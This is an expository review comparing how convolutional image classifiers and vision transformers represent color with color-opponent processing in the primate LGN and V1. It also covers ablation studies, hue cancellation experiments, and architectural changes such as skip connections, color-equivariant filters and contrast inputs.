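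An additive code sums the parts of an image, so a red circle beside a blue square gives the same total as a blue circle beside a red square. Uselis and colleagues acknowledge that their lists of concepts leave out which property belongs to which object, a difficulty vision scientists call the binding problem.

*Foveated Probes Recover Localized Binding Information in Vision Foundation Models* (2026) presents a task designed to isolate the binding of color and shape. Each image is a white canvas of 384 × 384 pixels with one small target and between 10 and 50 other objects, some with the target's shape in another color and others with its color in another shape. Every image therefore contains objects that would mislead a classifier that detects only color or only shape. To identify the target, the classifier must detect the right combination. According to the title, probes that concentrate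 on part of the image can recover this information, which would mean that at least some of the binding is in the network's responses at particular locations.

CLIP also seems to link color to the right part of a scene only under some conditions. Arias and colleagues showed it single shapes on plain backgrounds and had it complete the sentence "The color of the object is …" with a color name. When the shape and background both had a hue, CLIP chose the shape's color 83% of the time, and when the sentence was about the background instead, it chose the background's color 81% of the time. When a black, white or grey shape was on a colored background, CLIP gave the background's color in more than 99% of cases, even though the sentence was about the shape.

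In the version of CLIP that Arias and colleagues studied, units in the early layers divide in a similar way to those in older classifiers. Many responded to black, white or grey in pictures of printed color words, and the researchers link these units to basic shapes and fine detail. A second large group responded to particular hues. Units for specific color words became more common with depth, as the network combined strokes into letters and letters into words.

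## Comparison with color opponency in the primate visual system

Physiologists found color-opponent cells in monkeys decades before anyone trained a convolutional classifier. Most of their recordings are from macaques, whose color vision is much like that of humans. In both, color signals pass from the cones in the retina to the lateral geniculate nucleus (LGN), a relay in the thalamus, and then to the primary visual cortex (V1).

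### From cones to the thalamus

A single cone cannot signal color, because it can respond equally to a weak light at its best wavelength and a stronger light at a wavelength it absorbs less well. The retina therefore compares the responses of different cone types, much as a first-layer filter compares channels. *Functional Organization for Color Appearance Mechanisms in Primary Visual Cortex* (Li, Garg et al., 2020) lists four such comparisons. Two oppose L and M cones (L+M− and M+L−, where plus marks the cone type that excites the cell and minus the type that inhibits it), and the other two oppose S cones to L and M cones together.

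De Valois, Abramov and Jacobs (1966) recorded from LGN cells while showing monkeys lights of different wavelengths. Many cells fired faster than their resting rate for some wavelengths and slower for others. Because these cells fire even at rest, inhibition is visible as a drop in firing rate, whereas a rectifier in a convolutional network can hide it.

Derrington, Krauskopf and Lennie (1984) measured which direction in color space each LGN cell preferred. According to Flachot, the color cells preferred directions along two axes, L − M and S compared with L + M. These axes later defined the DKL color space, named after the three researchers.

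Neither axis matches the hues people call pure. Li and colleagues describe the two ends of the first as pinkish and greenish, and those of the second as violet and lime. To explain how people see pure red, green, yellow and blue, models of color vision add a later stage that mixes the two kinds of signal:

| Pure hue | L/M signal | S signal |
|---|---|---|
| Red | L+M− | S+ |
| Green | M+L− | S− |
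| Yellow | L+M− | S− |
| Blue | M+L− | S+ |

The L/M and S signals reach V1 in separate cells, so the mixing cannot happen before then.

### Color cells in V1

Li and colleagues looked for this mixing of cone signals in the upper layers of V1 in macaques. They showed the animals patterns that changed the signal of one cone type at a time and mapped which patches of cortex responded. In a typical map, 84.2% of the points combined L and M signals of opposite sign. S signals overlapped with all the L/M combinations about equally, as the models require.

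Individual neurons followed the map only loosely. In the L+M− patches, 70.7% of the hue-tuned neurons preferred colors near the pinkish end of the L − M axis, but 28.0% preferred colors near the greenish end. In the M+L− patches, 56.9% preferred greenish colors and 41.3% pinkish ones. Only about 1% of the neurons in these patches preferred hues near violet or lime, so the S signals seem to have shifted preferences less than the models suggest. The test colors may partly explain this, because their S-cone changes were as small as their L- and M-cone changes, well below what the monitor could produce.

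Other recordings give different distributions of preferred colors. Wachtler, Sejnowski and Albright (2003), in *Representation of Color Stimuli in Awake Macaque Primary Visual Cortex*, showed uniform patches on a grey background and found a continuum of preferred color directions. A conference abstract on the part of V1 that handles the center of gaze, *Neural mechanisms of color encoding in macaque V1*, reports that 110 of 595 neurons were tuned to color, with a strong bias toward the blue–orange axis and toward green. Of these, 107 preferred one hue and three preferred two.

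In a 2011 review, Shapley and Hawken divided the color-responsive cells of V1 into single-opponent and double-opponent cells. *Cortical double-opponent cells and human color perception* (Shapley, Nunez and Gordon, 2019) describes single-opponent cells as having no preferred orientation, and double-opponent cells as preferring a particular orientation and medium spatial frequencies, around two cycles per degree of visual angle.

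Double-opponent cells often respond to brightness too. In *The spatial transformation of color in the primary visual cortex* (2001), Johnson, Hawken and Shapley compared neurons' responses to patterns that varied only in color or only in brightness. Of the 167 neurons sampled, 48 responded strongly and about equally to both, a few preferred color, and the rest preferred brightness. The 48 neurons responded best to color patterns of a certain fineness and weakly to very coarse ones, a property commonly used to identify double-opponent cells.

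The two cell types may also explain why people detect faint color best in large areas but see strong color as more vivid in fine patterns. When Nunez and colleagues raised the contrast of their red–grey checkerboard, its apparent saturation rose much more steeply than that of the uniform red square. Shapley and colleagues propose that single-opponent cells dominate at low contrast and double-opponent cells at high contrast. The evidence for this is saturation ratings from nine people, and recordings from cortical neurons could test it directly.

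### Color and orientation in the same neurons

For decades, textbooks said that separate neurons in V1 handle color and form. The color neurons were thought to sit in "blobs", small patches that stain darkly for the enzyme cytochrome oxidase, and to prefer no particular orientation. Some physiologists disagreed early on. *Concomitant sensitivity to orientation, direction, and color of cells* found no relationship between a cell's sensitivity to orientation and its sensitivity to color, and found that most cells in the layers studied were selective for several properties.

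Garg, Li and colleagues (2019) tested the textbook view on a much larger scale. They gave neurons a protein that glows when the cell is active, so they could follow thousands of cells at once under a microscope. They tried about 500 combinations of color and shape to find each neuron's best stimulus (Neuroscience News, *Deciphering how the brain encodes color and shape*). The survey covered over 4,000 neurons in four macaques and used moving lines in 12 colors (Sanders, *Vision cells can pull double duty in the brain*).

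Garg's doctoral thesis, *Representation and Spatial Organization of Color and Orientation*, gives the proportions for the upper layers of V1:

| Group of neurons | Share of all neurons |
|---|---|
| Prefer color to black-and-white patterns | 46.4% |
| Respond more than twice as strongly to color | 19.1% |
| … and are strongly selective for orientation | 11.6% |
| … and are poorly tuned for orientation | 7.5% |

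About 61% of the strongly color-preferring neurons were also selective for orientation. According to the captions in Geometry Matters' *Deciphering the brain’s color and shape coding*, this meant they responded at least twice as strongly to their preferred orientation as to the one at right angles to it. Most of these neurons were far from the blobs, while those poorly tuned for orientation were close to them.

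This helps to explain why earlier researchers linked color to the blobs. Chatterjee, Ohki and Reid (2021), in *Chromatic micromaps in primary visual cortex*, found that neurons responding to uniform color formed clusters that coincided with the blobs. When the color stimuli had spatial structure, the color-responsive areas extended well beyond the blobs. An experiment that uses only uniform color will find mostly blob neurons, for the same reason that such a test misses filter B.

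Recordings from human neurons are rare. Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in a conference abstract, *Joint representation of color and orientation in human V1*, that about 20% of more than 600 neurons were tuned to both color and orientation. In some neurons, changing the color also changed the orientation tuning. The 20% figure isn't directly comparable with Garg's 11.6%, which counts only neurons that strongly prefer color to black and white.

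Brain imaging gives similar results at a coarser scale. *Representation of color, form, and their conjunction* found information about both color and form in almost every visual area it examined, from V1 to V4 and beyond. The exception was one color region with no detectable information about form. But each measurement pools many neurons, so neighboring cells that separately encode color and form could produce the same result.

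### The comparison point by point

Researchers measured the two systems in different ways, which limits how closely the results can match.

| | Primates | Classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Signals from L, M and S cones | Red, green and blue values from an image file |
| Color axes | Two, L − M and S − (L + M), from recordings in the LGN | Two, orange–blue and magenta–green, from first-layer weights in 35 copies of AlexNet |
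| Center-surround organization | Round receptive fields in the retina and LGN, then many oriented ones in V1 | In InceptionV1, oriented color-contrast units in the first layer and color center-surround units in the third, from visualizations and weights |
| Single- and double-opponent stages | Single-opponent cells in the LGN, both types in V1, from recordings | Double-opponent units in AlexNet's first layer; in VGG networks, single-opponent units first and double-opponent ones by the fourth layer, from recolored patches |
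| Range of preferred hues | Two axes in the LGN, more hues in V1, no preferred axis in V2 | Many hues in early layers, mainly blue and orange in late ones |
| Color and orientation | Many V1 neurons selective for both | Oriented color-contrast units beside achromatic Gabor filters |

Both systems have two color axes, but the axes point in different directions. An approximate conversion from the light of a display's three channels to cone signals is:

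L = 0.38R + 0.58G + 0.04B

M = 0.20R + 0.72G + 0.08B

S = 0.02R + 0.13G + 0.85B

Subtracting gives the two cone-opponent signals:

L − M = 0.18R − 0.14G − 0.04B

S − (L + M)/2 = −0.27R − 0.52G + 0.79B

Both are weighted sums of the three channels, so a first-layer filter could compute either one, except that image files encode brightness nonlinearly. AlexNet's color filters tend toward other directions. The next table shows the cone-opponent signals produced by a small step from grey along each of the filters' two axes.

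| Step from grey in (R, G, B) | L − M | S − (L + M)/2 | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orange (0.1, 0, −0.1) | 0.022 | −0.106 | L+M− with S− |
| Blue (−0.1, 0, 0.1) | −0.022 | 0.106 | M+L− with S+ |
| Magenta (0.1, −0.2, 0.1) | 0.042 | 0.156 | L+M− with S+ |
| Green (−0.1, 0.2, −0.1) | −0.042 | −0.156 | M+L− with S− |

Every step mixes both cone-opponent signals, in the combinations that models of color vision assign to yellow, blue, red and green, in that order. *Processing of chromatic information in a deep convolutional neural network* compares AlexNet's two directions with those of cells in the thalamus, but by this calculation AlexNet's directions are closer to the mixed stage that Li and colleagues looked for in V1. The match is loose, because any axis that avoids the two cone-opponent axes lies in one of two pairs of opposite quadrants, and two such axes would lie in different pairs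 about half the time by chance.

In primates, center-surround receptive fields come before the oriented ones in V1, whereas InceptionV1 first forms oriented color-contrast units and combines them into center-surround units two layers later. Lindsey and colleagues' networks, which had a narrow bottleneck layer, showed the primate order, so ordinary classifiers may lack it because they have no such layer.

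The early round cells also compute something different from InceptionV1's center-surround units. An LGN cell that is excited by L cones in its center and inhibited by M cones in its surround works much like filter D, which subtracts green on one side from red on the other. The cell responds to uniform red and also to a white spot on black. An InceptionV1 unit that prefers green surrounded by purple compares colors across space, so its nearest counterpart is a double-opponent cell. Early researchers assumed that double-opponent cells in V1 were also round, but later researchers found that many prefer a particular orientation.

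An oriented double-opponent cell can be very similar to filter B. In *Coding of chromatic spatial contrast by macaque V1 neurons*, De and Horwitz describe a hypothetical cell that compares color signals between the left and right halves of its receptive field. This cell detects vertical color edges if it adds the signals from the two halves linearly and with equal weight. Every first-layer unit in a classifier is linear before its rectifier, but real V1 neurons are often less simple. Only 18.4% of the 13,117 visually responsive neurons that Li and colleagues imaged had a measurable linear receptive field for any of the test patterns.

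In the VGG networks, single-opponent units appear before double-opponent units, as in the primate visual pathway, while AlexNet has double-opponent units from the start. Flachot attributes this difference to filter size, so the order in VGG may reflect how many small filters it takes to cover a color boundary more than any similarity to the brain.

### Flachot's similarities and differences

Flachot concludes that the similarities between classifiers and primate vision outweigh the differences. According to the thesis, both devote a lot of computing power to color, have single- and double-opponent units in early stages, are more sensitive to hue than to saturation, and arrange colors along similar perceptual dimensions.

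Flachot's thesis compares the sharp rise in color responses in AlexNet's last convolutional layer with V4 and VO, two color-responsive areas later in the visual pathway. It also compares the division between color and luminance filters in AlexNet's two streams with a similar separation in the human visual system. Newer V1 recordings weaken the second comparison, because AlexNet's filters form two distinct groups, whereas V1 neurons range continuously from color-preferring to brightness-preferring, and many respond well to both.

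*The “super-importance of hue” in psychophysics, physiology, and AI*, a conference abstract, gives the third similarity limited independent support. It found that people are better at detecting changes in hue than changes in color strength, but only for orangish colors. Objects in several image databases were also overwhelmingly orangish. Networks trained on such images, for tasks including object recognition, had a similar pattern of thresholds to people. The bias in the images may cause both patterns, though the abstract does not include a network trained on images without it.

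The evidence for similar perceptual dimensions comes from networks that Flachot and colleagues trained on a different task, naming an object's surface color under changing light. This ability is called color constancy. The researchers generated more than 450,000 images with computer graphics, combining 1,600 surface colors, 279 natural lights and 2,115 object shapes. On a scale from 0 (no constancy) to 1 (perfect constancy), a simple convolutional network called DeepCC averaged 0.75, around the highest values measured in people. The other networks scored close to 1.

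Flachot and colleagues then compared the distances between colors in each network's layers with human judgments of color similarity. DeepCC's arrangement was by far the closest to the human one and grew closer with depth. The more accurate networks, including one built on the ResNet design, moved away from it. Some networks therefore have human-like color dimensions, but training for high accuracy did not produce them. The networks learned to identify surface colors, so the result does not carry over directly to object classifiers.

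#### Hue preferences that narrow with depth

The first of the two main differences Flachot describes is in the range of hues that each stage prefers. In the macaque, color cells in the LGN prefer two axes, those in V1 prefer a wider range, and those in V2 show no preferred axis. Flachot and Gegenfurtner found nearly the opposite in classifiers, where preferences narrow toward blue and orange.

The difference between classifiers and primates depends partly on which stages one compares. A classifier has no retina or LGN, so its first layer might correspond to V1, and in that case both stages prefer a range of hues. The remaining difference is that this range narrows in later layers of classifiers but not in V2. The distribution in V1 is also uncertain, since Wachtler and colleagues found a continuum while the recordings at the center of gaze showed a bias toward blue and orange. Settling the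 question would require showing the same colors to V1, V2 and several layers of a network, and calculating the preferred hues in the same color space.

Individual classifier units and V1 neurons also differ in how they are tuned to hue. Nearly all the color-tuned V1 neurons with receptive fields at the center of gaze had one preferred hue, as a linear combination of cone signals would. Some classifier units respond to two nearly opposite hues in the same part of the image, but only three of the 110 V1 neurons may have had similar tuning.

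#### Sensitivity to the loss of color

The other main difference Flachot reports is that the networks are hypersensitive to color deprivation, meaning their performance drops more than people's when color is removed. People also recognize and remember greyscale photographs less well than color ones, particularly when the object has a typical color, as a lemon does.

Some of this gap may come from different exposure to images without color. A network trained only on color photographs has processed no greyscale images before the test, while people are used to black-and-white pictures and to seeing in dim light, when cones contribute little. Training a network on both color and greyscale images would show how much of the gap is due to experience.

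### What color matching can show about opponent units

Psychologists had evidence for opponent colors before physiologists recorded from opponent cells. In the hue cancellation experiments of Jameson and Hurvich (1955), an observer looked at a light of a single wavelength and added a second light until one hue disappeared. The amount of green light needed to cancel the redness of the first light measured how red it looked. Plotted against wavelength, these amounts gave a red–green curve and a yellow–blue curve, each with positive and negative parts. Many textbooks treat these curves as the first measurements of opponent color mechanisms.

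Vila-Tomás, Hernández-Cámara and Malo (2023), in *Artificial psychophysics questions classical hue cancellation experiments*, repeated the hue cancellation procedure with artificial networks. In their first trials, networks with no built-in opponency gave curves like those of people. Training could have caused this, or the experiment itself could have forced the result. To find out which, they used a network that cannot have learned anything, because its output is identical to its input.

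Vila-Tomás and colleagues used a program to adjust the amounts of four lights, at 475, 500, 580 and 700 nanometers (blue, green, yellow and red), until the mixture came as close as possible to grey in the network's representation. They did this for three representations: RGB, cone signals, and a set of opponent channels. All three gave nearly the same opponent curves, which were close to the human ones.

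A constructed example shows why. An observer that stores only R, G and B, with no opponent units, sees a dull orange, (0.8, 0.5, 0.2), and has to turn it grey by adding colored lights. The first row uses red, cyan, yellow and blue lights, and the second replaces red and cyan with magenta and green.

| Lights available | Amounts added | Result | Rule for the amounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red or cyan, yellow or blue | 0.3 cyan, 0.3 blue | (0.8, 0.8, 0.8) | R − G and G − B |
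| Magenta or green, yellow or blue | 0.3 green, 0.6 blue | (0.8, 0.8, 0.8) | R − G and R − B |

If an amount is negative, the observer needs the other light of the pair. For a bluish (0.2, 0.5, 0.8), the first set of lights gives −0.3 for both differences, and adding 0.3 red and 0.3 yellow again produces grey. The amounts are signed color differences, although the observer computes no differences. Changing the lights changes one of the rules from G − B to R − B for the same observer.

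Vila-Tomás and colleagues found this dependence in their networks too. When they moved the four lights away from the classical wavelengths, the curves departed from the human ones, and an exhaustive search found that the classical wavelengths gave the best match. They conclude that the curves reflect the lights and the way colors mix, and do not reveal how the observer represents color internally.

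The same caution applies to classifiers, because human-like color matches cannot distinguish a network with opponent units from one that copies its input. Showing opponency requires evidence from inside the network, either from the weights of first-layer filters or from responses that rise and fall around a baseline, as in the tests on small bottleneck networks. For the brain, Vila-Tomás and colleagues consider direct recordings, such as those of De Valois and of Derrington, the strongest evidence. They also consider arguments from the statistics of natural colors stronger than hue cancellation. Their result does not cast doubt on those recordings or imply that the hues people see as pure are a by-product of the cancelling lights.

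## What color units contribute to classification

A classifier can contain many color units without depending on them. The simplest way to measure its dependence on color is to remove color from its input. In a preliminary experiment, Rafegas and colleagues tested VGG-M on a subset of ImageNet photographs, first in color and then in greyscale. Top-1 error, the share of images for which the network's top prediction is wrong, rose from 27.50% to 51.12%. Top-5 error, the share for which the correct category is not among its top five predictions, rose from 10.14% to 26.37%. They concluded that the common belief in computer vision that color is dispensable has no basis. Engilberge and colleagues also report that VGG and AlexNet perform differently on color and greyscale images.

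VGG-M's top prediction was still correct for almost half of the greyscale images, so color isn't necessary for much of its performance. But the rise in error is a poor estimate of what the color units contribute, because greyscale input affects much more than just those units.

### What else changes in a greyscale image

The four two-position filters from earlier show part of the problem. The table gives their sums for an edge with pure red on the left and pure green on the right, and for a greyscale copy of that edge, where the usual conversion turns the red into 0.299 and the green into 0.587.

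| Filter | What it computes | Red–green edge | Greyscale copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | R − G, added over both positions | 0 | 0 |
| B | R − G on the left minus R − G on the right | 2 | 0 |
| C | total light on the left minus total light on the right | 0 | −0.86 |
| D | red on the left minus green on the right | 0 | −0.29 |

Removing the color silences B, as intended. But C, which has no color preference, now has a sum of −0.86 at an edge it missed before, and a unit with the opposite weights would output 0.86. Every later layer therefore also receives altered signals from the achromatic units.

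Greyscale photographs are also unfamiliar to the network, because few appear in training. For example, InceptionV1's black-and-white units might respond only to a road or a cloudy sky in an ordinary photograph, but almost everywhere in a greyscale copy. Later units may then respond as they would to a black-and-white portrait, for instance. If VGG-M has similar units, some of its errors on greyscale images come from misleading signals rather than missing ones.

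### Networks trained without color

Training a second network on greyscale copies of the same photographs controls for the unfamiliarity of greyscale test images. Suppose a VGG-M trained and tested on greyscale had a top-1 error of 33% (an invented figure). Color information would then reduce error by 5.5 percentage points on this task, and the other 18.1 points of the rise in error would come from testing a color-trained network on greyscale images.

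A network that never receives color can use all of its filters for shape and texture, which may partly make up for the loss. This comparison therefore measures how much color improves accuracy after that adjustment, not how much the color units contribute in the original network. The improvement depends on the task. *Face recognition in grayscale* found that face-recognition networks reach virtually identical accuracy whether they train on color or grayscale images, even when the test images are in color. Tahur (2022), in *Full Color Deep Networks*, cites earlier work that found color more important when there are many classes.

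More recent figures come from semantic segmentation, the task of labeling every pixel of an image. In *Improved Robustness from Biologically Inspired Sparse Contrast Representations*, Stracke, Nimmermann and colleagues (2025) trained a small DeepLabv3+ network on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes, and tested it on scenes in harder conditions. One version received RGB images. Another received three copies of the average of the channels, which removes all color. The scores are the intersection over union between predicted and true areas, averaged over classes and expressed as percentages.

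| Test images | Trained on color | Trained on greyscale |
|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 59.1 | 59.1 |
| Night (Dark Zurich) | 9.6 | 17.1 |
| Fog | 36.1 | 47.2 |
| Rain | 32.2 | 37.1 |
| Snow | 25.3 | 34.7 |

On familiar scenes, color made no difference to the score. In every other condition the color network did worse, probably because the colors it had learned to rely on change with the light and weather. Both versions started from weights pretrained on another task, so this is a weaker test than training each from scratch. It is also weak evidence about ImageNet, where color may separate categories that have similar shapes.

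### Removing the units

The direct test of how much color units contribute is ablation. The units' outputs are set to zero, the images stay in color, and the drop in accuracy is measured. Removing any large group of units does some damage, so the drop should be compared with the drop from removing random units. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) makes this comparison for class-selective channels in a trained ResNet-50. Removing channels in order of how strongly they favored one class did less damage than removing them in random order, so a strong class preference doesn't guarantee that the network needs a unit. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018) reports that most single units have little impact on accuracy, and that class selectivity doesn't correlate strongly with impact.

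In shallow layers, units selective for simple features may contribute more to classification than unselective units. *Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation* (2018) describes earlier work in which removing orientation-selective filters from shallow layers hurt classification more than removing unselective ones, while removing filters from deeper layers had little overall effect. Color-contrast units also respond selectively to simple features and appear in early layers, so removing them may also hurt classification more than removing unselective filters, but this is a guess.

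Sanchez-Cesteros and colleagues wrote in 2023 that there were no earlier ablation studies of color selectivity, and ran one on VGG-16, DenseNet-121 and ResNet-50. They divided the filters of the last convolutional block into four groups by their greyscale index, with boundaries at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, and removed one group at a time. Removing the more color-selective groups tended to cost more accuracy, but not reliably:

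- In DenseNet-121, trained on Tiny ImageNet (200 classes), removing the two most color-selective groups cost 14 and 16 percentage points. The intact network had an accuracy of only 28%, so either group accounted for at least half of it.
- In VGG-16, trained on Imagenette (ten ImageNet classes), the largest loss was 21 points, and it came from the group with indexes between 0.25 and 0.5.
- In ResNet-50, no group cost more than 2 points on any of the four image sets.

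The paper describes no control in which randomly chosen filters were removed. It does report little correlation between a group's share of the filters and the loss from removing it (between −0.09 and 0.35 in the three unmodified networks). Group size is therefore unlikely to explain the whole pattern, but removing the same number of arbitrary filters might have done at least as much damage.

Their first attempt used ten narrower groups and showed no significant changes, perhaps because the remaining filters could compensate for a small loss. The 2018 study of cumulative ablation mentions a similar effect, where removing two units together often does more damage than the combined damage from removing each alone.

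These results all concern the last block, whose filters respond to color mixed with texture and parts of objects, so they don't measure what early color-contrast or center-surround units contribute. A test of those early units would start from a labeled set such as InceptionV1's and hold each color unit's output at its average over many photographs, because a constant zero may be an unusual input for the next layer. As controls, it would remove equal numbers of random units and of achromatic edge units from the same layer. It should also record accuracy per class, since a small overall drop could hide a large one for lemons or fire engines.

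In three of the four image sets, the hues that the last block's filters preferred correlated with the hues of the pixels at 0.6 or higher. On Flowers, a set of 102 flower species, the correlation was only 0.17 to 0.32. Yellow-green was the most common hue there, mostly in the background, but more filters preferred orange-yellow, which was more common in the flowers. Training seems to have favored colors that help identify the object over colors that are common in the image.

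### A shortcut from the first block to the last

Another approach is to change how a network handles color and test whether it classifies better. Sanchez-Cesteros and colleagues added a long skip connection that sends the first block's output directly to the last block, while keeping the usual path through the layers between them. The idea came from a direct connection between the LGN and V4 in primates. In VGG-16, three rounds of max pooling shrink the first block's 64 channels from 112 × 112 positions to 14 × 14, and the last block receives them alongside the fourth block's 512 channels. This adds 64 × 512 × 3 × 3 = 294,912 weights, or about 0.2% of the network.

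Accuracy rose in every case (percentages, without and with the connection):

| Images | Classes | VGG-16 | DenseNet-121 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagenette | 10 | 64 → 74 | 68 → 75 | 66 → 70 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 200 | 20 → 23 | 28 → 29 | 24 → 27 |
| Birds | 315 | 47 → 62 | 60 → 77 | 65 → 74 |
| Flowers | 102 | 25 → 43 | 48 → 57 | 45 → 57 |

Each figure is the best of five training runs, chosen by validation accuracy, so the gains of 1 to 3 points on Tiny ImageNet could be luck, but the gains on birds and flowers are too large for that.

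It is less clear whether color produced the gains. Color helps in classifying the bird and flower sets, and removing the most color-selective filters lowered the modified networks' accuracy by up to 10 points more than the originals'. But the first block also sends edges and fine texture through the shortcut, which would help distinguish one bird from another. The modified networks had more filters with low color selectivity, and Sanchez-Cesteros and colleagues think the shortcut probably also improves the handling of achromatic texture. Sending only the achromatic channels through the shortcut would show how much of the gain remains without color.

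Tahur instead tried to preserve color through the whole network. After an ordinary first layer, color is no longer a separate dimension of the data. Tahur's networks use three-dimensional filters that slide across the color channels as well as the image, so every layer keeps a color dimension. They have fewer filters than ordinary networks, to keep the number of weights about equal. Tahur tested both kinds on colored versions of MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothing), varying how reliably an item's hue indicated its class. Both were about equally accurate on the regular tasks, but Tahur's networks learned more about color even when the task didn't require it, and did better on later tasks that did. So keeping color separate preserves information that an ordinary network may discard.

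### Building in hue families

InceptionV1 learned families of units that repeat the same pattern in different hues, though with gaps. *Color Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (2023) builds such families into the design. The network learns one filter and gets the others by rotating its hue. For example, rotating the weights (1, −1, 0) by 120° twice gives (0, 1, −1) and (−1, 0, 1):

| Input | (1, −1, 0) | (0, 1, −1) | (−1, 0, 1) |
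|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Green | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Blue | 0 | −1 | 1 |

Changing the color of the input moves the same three responses to different units, as hue equivariance requires. A network that learns a pattern in red therefore also learns it in green and blue. If a later layer keeps only the largest of the three responses, it gets 1 for every color. The network can then recognize a flower in a color that was absent from its training data, but it can't use color to tell two species apart.

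Rotating a filter's hue by 120° only swaps its channels, but Yang, O'Mahony and Allen-Blanchette point out in *Learning Color Equivariant Representations* (2024) that smaller rotations can produce invalid values. Rotating pure red by 60° around the grey axis of RGB space gives (0.67, 0.67, −0.33), and no image contains negative blue. The real yellow at that hue is (1, 1, 0), so the rotated filter's response doesn't quite match what exact equivariance requires. According to Yang and colleagues, such invalid values also degrade performance. They transform the image instead of the filter, which reduced the equivariance error by more than three orders of magnitude, and they extend the method to saturation and luminance. They report that their networks generalize well to unfamiliar color shifts and learn better from few examples than conventional networks do. These benefits come from treating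 color changes consistently, which helps when an object's color varies but may hurt when color identifies the object.

### Giving the network opponent colors

Stracke and colleagues also tested whether it helps to compute color opponency before the image enters the network. Their color-opponent version converts each pixel to three values: the average of red, green and blue; half of R − G; and a comparison of blue with red and green. It then subtracts from each channel the average of five increasingly blurred copies of that channel. Uniform areas become zero, so the R − G channel responds much like a double-opponent center-surround unit. The single-color version skips the conversion and extracts contrast from red, green and blue separately.

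There is a mathematical reason to expect little difference. The conversion is linear and reversible, and the blurring treats every channel alike, so each input's channels are a fixed linear mixture of the other's at every pixel. Any first-layer unit possible on one input therefore has an exact equivalent on the other, with different weights. Only training can favor one version, for instance because the starting weights suit RGB better.

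The scores for fog, rain and snow agree with this. Each cell gives the color-opponent, single-color and plain RGB scores, in that order.

| Network | Fog | Rain | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabv3+ | 49.5 / 50.7 / 39.2 | 38.9 / 38.6 / 33.3 | 33.0 / 32.6 / 24.2 |
| Mask2Former | 61.6 / 63.8 / 64.7 | 44.5 / 44.9 / 49.9 | 47.5 / 47.0 / 48.2 |
| UPerNet | 46.1 / 45.7 / 45.4 | 34.3 / 33.4 / 35.4 | 26.7 / 27.8 / 26.9 |
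| SegFormer | 57.8 / 54.6 / 63.7 | 43.4 / 42.2 / 45.5 | 42.6 / 41.9 / 46.9 |
| InternImage | 80.3 / 81.4 / 84.1 | 70.1 / 71.9 / 74.2 | 70.3 / 70.7 / 74.2 |

Color-opponent input outperformed single-color input for two of the five networks in fog, for three in rain, and for three in snow. Most of the gaps are smaller than the variation between training runs. Plain RGB outperformed both in 10 of the 15 combinations of network and weather. Stracke and colleagues write that contrast inputs help across architectures in fog and snow, but their figures show a clear gain only for DeepLabv3+.

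The contrast inputs did help that network at night. Its score on Dark Zurich rose from 7.6 with RGB to 17.5 with opponent colors, 18.5 with single colors and 18.4 with greyscale contrast. Opponent colors helped least, so the gain comes from contrast rather than opponency.

Contrast inputs made ConvNeXt-Tiny, a small classifier trained on CIFAR-100, more robust to most of the image corruptions tested. The exceptions were impulse noise (stray extreme pixels), some kinds of blur, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression.

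### When training discourages color

Some training methods push a network to ignore color. Many self-supervised methods, which learn without labels, make two altered copies of each photograph and train the network to produce similar outputs for both. The alterations often include random hue changes or conversion to greyscale. Suppose a flower is red in one copy and blue in the other. A unit that measures redness as R − (G + B)/2 gives 1 for the red flower and −0.5 for the blue one, while a petal-shape unit gives 0.9 for both. If the penalty is the squared difference, the color unit adds 2.25 and the shape unit adds nothing, so training reduces the network's reliance on the color unit. Labels can have the same effect in a classifier, because hue is no evidence for the label "rose" if a rose keeps that label when its hue changes. Zini and colleagues proposed Planckian Jitter, a milder alternative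 that changes colors only as natural changes in lighting would.

Bianco (2025), in *Enhancing color selectivity in foundation models for downstream color vision tasks*, measured color selectivity in DINOv2, a self-supervised vision transformer. Its features are not convolutional units, but their responses to color and greyscale images can be compared in the same way. Bianco called a feature color-selective if its response to greyscale copies of colored digits was less than a quarter of its response to the originals. On average, about 10% of DINOv2's features were color-selective, compared with 26% in vision transformers trained with labels. Color-changing augmentation could explain the gap, but the models also differ in their training images and objectives, and Bianco didn't separate these causes.

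The supervised transformers were also better at naming colors. With a linear classifier on top of the fixed features, they averaged 77.0% on a set of vehicles in 15 colors, compared with 45.4% for DINOv2. Bianco links this gap to the share of color-selective features, but a ResNet-18 with only 7 color-selective features out of 512 scored 54.6%, more than any size of DINOv2. Evidently, features that respond only partly to color can identify it together.

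Bianco then altered DINOv2's features without retraining the model. The method leaves the color-selective and weakly selective features unchanged and replaces each non-selective one with the square root of its magnitude, keeping the sign. Because the features lie between −1 and 1, this makes them larger in magnitude and reduces the ratios between them. For example, 0.01 becomes 0.1 and 0.09 becomes 0.3, so the second value goes from nine times the first to three times. It isn't obvious why this should help with color, but accuracy rose from 45.4% to 58.6% on the vehicle colors and from 38.1% to 53.8% on the skin colors of cartoon faces. The change did not improve the outlining of shadows and skin in photographs or estimates of the color of the light in a scene. None of these tasks involves naming objects, so the gains don't show that more color selectivity would make a better object classifier.
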